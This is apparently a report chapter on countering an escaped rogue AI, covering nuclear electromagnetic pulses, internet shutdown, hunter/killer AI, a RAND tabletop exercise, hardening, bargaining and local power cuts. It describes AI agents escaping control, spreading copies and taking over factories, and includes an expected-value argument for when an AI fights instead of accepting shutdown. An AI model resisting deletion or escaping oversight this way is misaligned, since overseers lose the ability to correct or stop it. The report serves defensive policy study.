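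One option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can burn out the electronics attached to them. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long picks up 500 volts. But a single explosion exceeds three-quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States that strongly would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The military would also have to wait between detonations, because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each one.

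Vermeer thinks this could make sense only under four assumptions:

- The pulse does enough damage. Nobody can check this without setting one off, and a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold.
- The United States has enough suitable warheads and missiles.
- The attack harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to go on fighting.
- Other nuclear powers don't mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

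The third assumption looks especially doubtful. A pulse is likely to disrupt long power lines more than the electronics inside a solid building, so a well-prepared AI might still have working computers after the country's power grid failed.

A second option is to shut down the internet, so that copies of the AI can't spread or coordinate. Vermeer considered three ways. First, governments could disable the system that routes traffic between networks, but the United States would need control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most are probably abroad. Second, they could disable the directory that turns names into numerical addresses. This would be easier, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are American and the others are in friendly countries. But local copies of the directory would keep it partly working for about a day, and an AI could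 use the numerical addresses directly. Third, they could disconnect the physical links, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines, so this would slow traffic without stopping it.

Shutting down the internet would badly disrupt banks, emergency services and armed forces, and it would leave every existing copy of the AI running. People would then have to hunt for the copies without using the internet.

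The remaining option is to send specialised AI after the rogue one, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers and keeping up with an opponent that adapts. The hunter would also have to stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that an AI restricted enough to be safe might be too restricted to win. Its one advantage would be that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI had to find chips wherever it could. The collateral damage could be smaller than with the other options, unless the hunter also went rogue.

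Vermeer concluded that none of the three was reliable. He thought specialised AI was more likely to work than the other two, but still highly speculative. He suggested using it first, then restricting the internet, with nuclear pulses as a last resort. The order matters because the specialised AI needs the network, which a shutdown would cut, and data centres, which a pulse might destroy.

Only some of his doubts depend on how intelligent the AI is. A competent network engineer can connect to a computer by its numerical address, so even a bounded AI could work around the loss of the directory. Building fast new routes between continents is much harder, and a bounded AI might not manage it. The difference between a bounded and a runaway AI is greatest for the hunter, because its makers can keep improving it while a bounded AI stays the same.

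### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Officials would first have to recognise that they were fighting an AI. To test how they might decide, RAND ran an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 players acted as the US president's most senior national security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

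In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

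The players could not settle on a response in the first turn because the best one depended on who was attacking. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise to deter a move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks, but a government can hardly share control of its networks with China while preparing to fight it.

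They found measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a private channel to China, agreed beforehand, for this kind of emergency. By the second turn, many thought the AI had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They considered counterattacks ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but didn't know how best to carry them out. Some suggested that civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves, and others replied that civilians might wreck equipment the country needed.

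This is modest evidence about how real governments would behave. Only 17 of the 50 places went to current or former officials, and analysts filled the rest. The scenario also went straight from confusion to a worldwide infestation, so it couldn't show whether a quicker diagnosis would have helped. But the Hugging Face break-in supports the main finding. Hugging Face knew it had an intruder days before OpenAI used its own records to identify its agents as the cause. If the agents had been running on stolen weights in an unknown place, nobody would have had those records to check.

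### Hardening and defensive AI

People can harden systems before they know who will attack them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster over winning the AI race or slowing it down, partly by making its AI systems more resilient. The paper focuses on hostile states that use AI in war, but a power station that can survive a state's cyberattack is also better protected against a rogue AI.

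Software repairs keep working against a bounded AI, but they only delay a runaway one because it keeps finding new flaws. Physical separation is more reliable. However intelligent an AI is, it can't reach a water valve that turns only by hand or a backup disk on a shelf, although it might persuade somebody to plug the disk in.

AI can also defend computers whose owners install it. This carries less risk than using a hunter/killer AI because the defensive AI doesn't have to break into other people's computers. The developer of an escaped bounded AI can use the original to train programs that recognise the copies' behaviour. This is probably the best long-term defence against a bounded AI that has spread too widely to find every copy. Against a runaway AI, the defenders would need an AI of nearly equal ability that they could trust, and they might not know how to build one.

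### Bargaining and deterrence

Vermeer left out attempts to persuade, coerce or deter a rogue AI, but thought they would probably be critical to an overall strategy. The players in RAND's exercise couldn't bargain with an AI that didn't communicate, and asked for a better understanding of what such an AI might want.

Bargaining makes sense for an AI that expects to lose. Suppose it values victory at 100 and deletion at 0. People offer to store its weights and run it again later under supervision, which it values at 20. If it has a 10 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 10 to it, so it should accept if it thinks people will probably keep their word. If its chance is 60 per cent, fighting is worth 60, which is more than the offer is worth even if people are certain to keep their word. A bounded AI is more likely to face the low odds, and a runaway AI the high ones.

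Even a willing AI would be hard to make a deal with. People couldn't check that it had given up every copy of itself, and it couldn't take them to court if they broke their promise. Other AIs might also learn that escaping gets them an offer. Giving better terms to AIs that never escape would reduce the incentive to escape.

Deterrence works only if the AI expects to do better by behaving. If people intend to delete it whatever it does, threatening to delete it would not deter it, and it may attack early, like the desperate AIs that Sotala described. The AI also has to expect that people will identify it. In 2026 identification often took months, and an AI that knew this would have little to fear in the meantime. A runaway AI might still respond to threats while it depended on human power stations and factories, but after that people would have little left to threaten.

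### Cutting the power locally

When people know where an AI is running, Vermeer considers it better to cut power to a group of data centres, or even a region, than to use a nuclear pulse. Engineers would also have to disconnect the backup generators. The damage would be real but limited, and the authorities could restore the power afterwards.

Cutting power can be worthwhile against a bounded AI even if it fails to remove every copy. Suppose investigators shut down 18 of 20 equally large sites. An AI that doubles every 42 days would need about 140 days to recover, which gives people time to look for the other two, while one that doubles every four days would need only about 13 days. The method is useless against an AI scattered across household devices, because nobody can leave a million homes without power for long.

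A runaway AI is vulnerable to the same measure while it runs only in its developer's data centre. Once it has spread, finding and shutting down every site would probably take longer than the AI needs to create new ones, and none of the other measures could be relied on to stop it. A fast early response therefore matters most. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the alarm goes off, that would be fast enough to interrupt an intelligence explosion that needs days for each training run. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it was not running such monitors on those tests.
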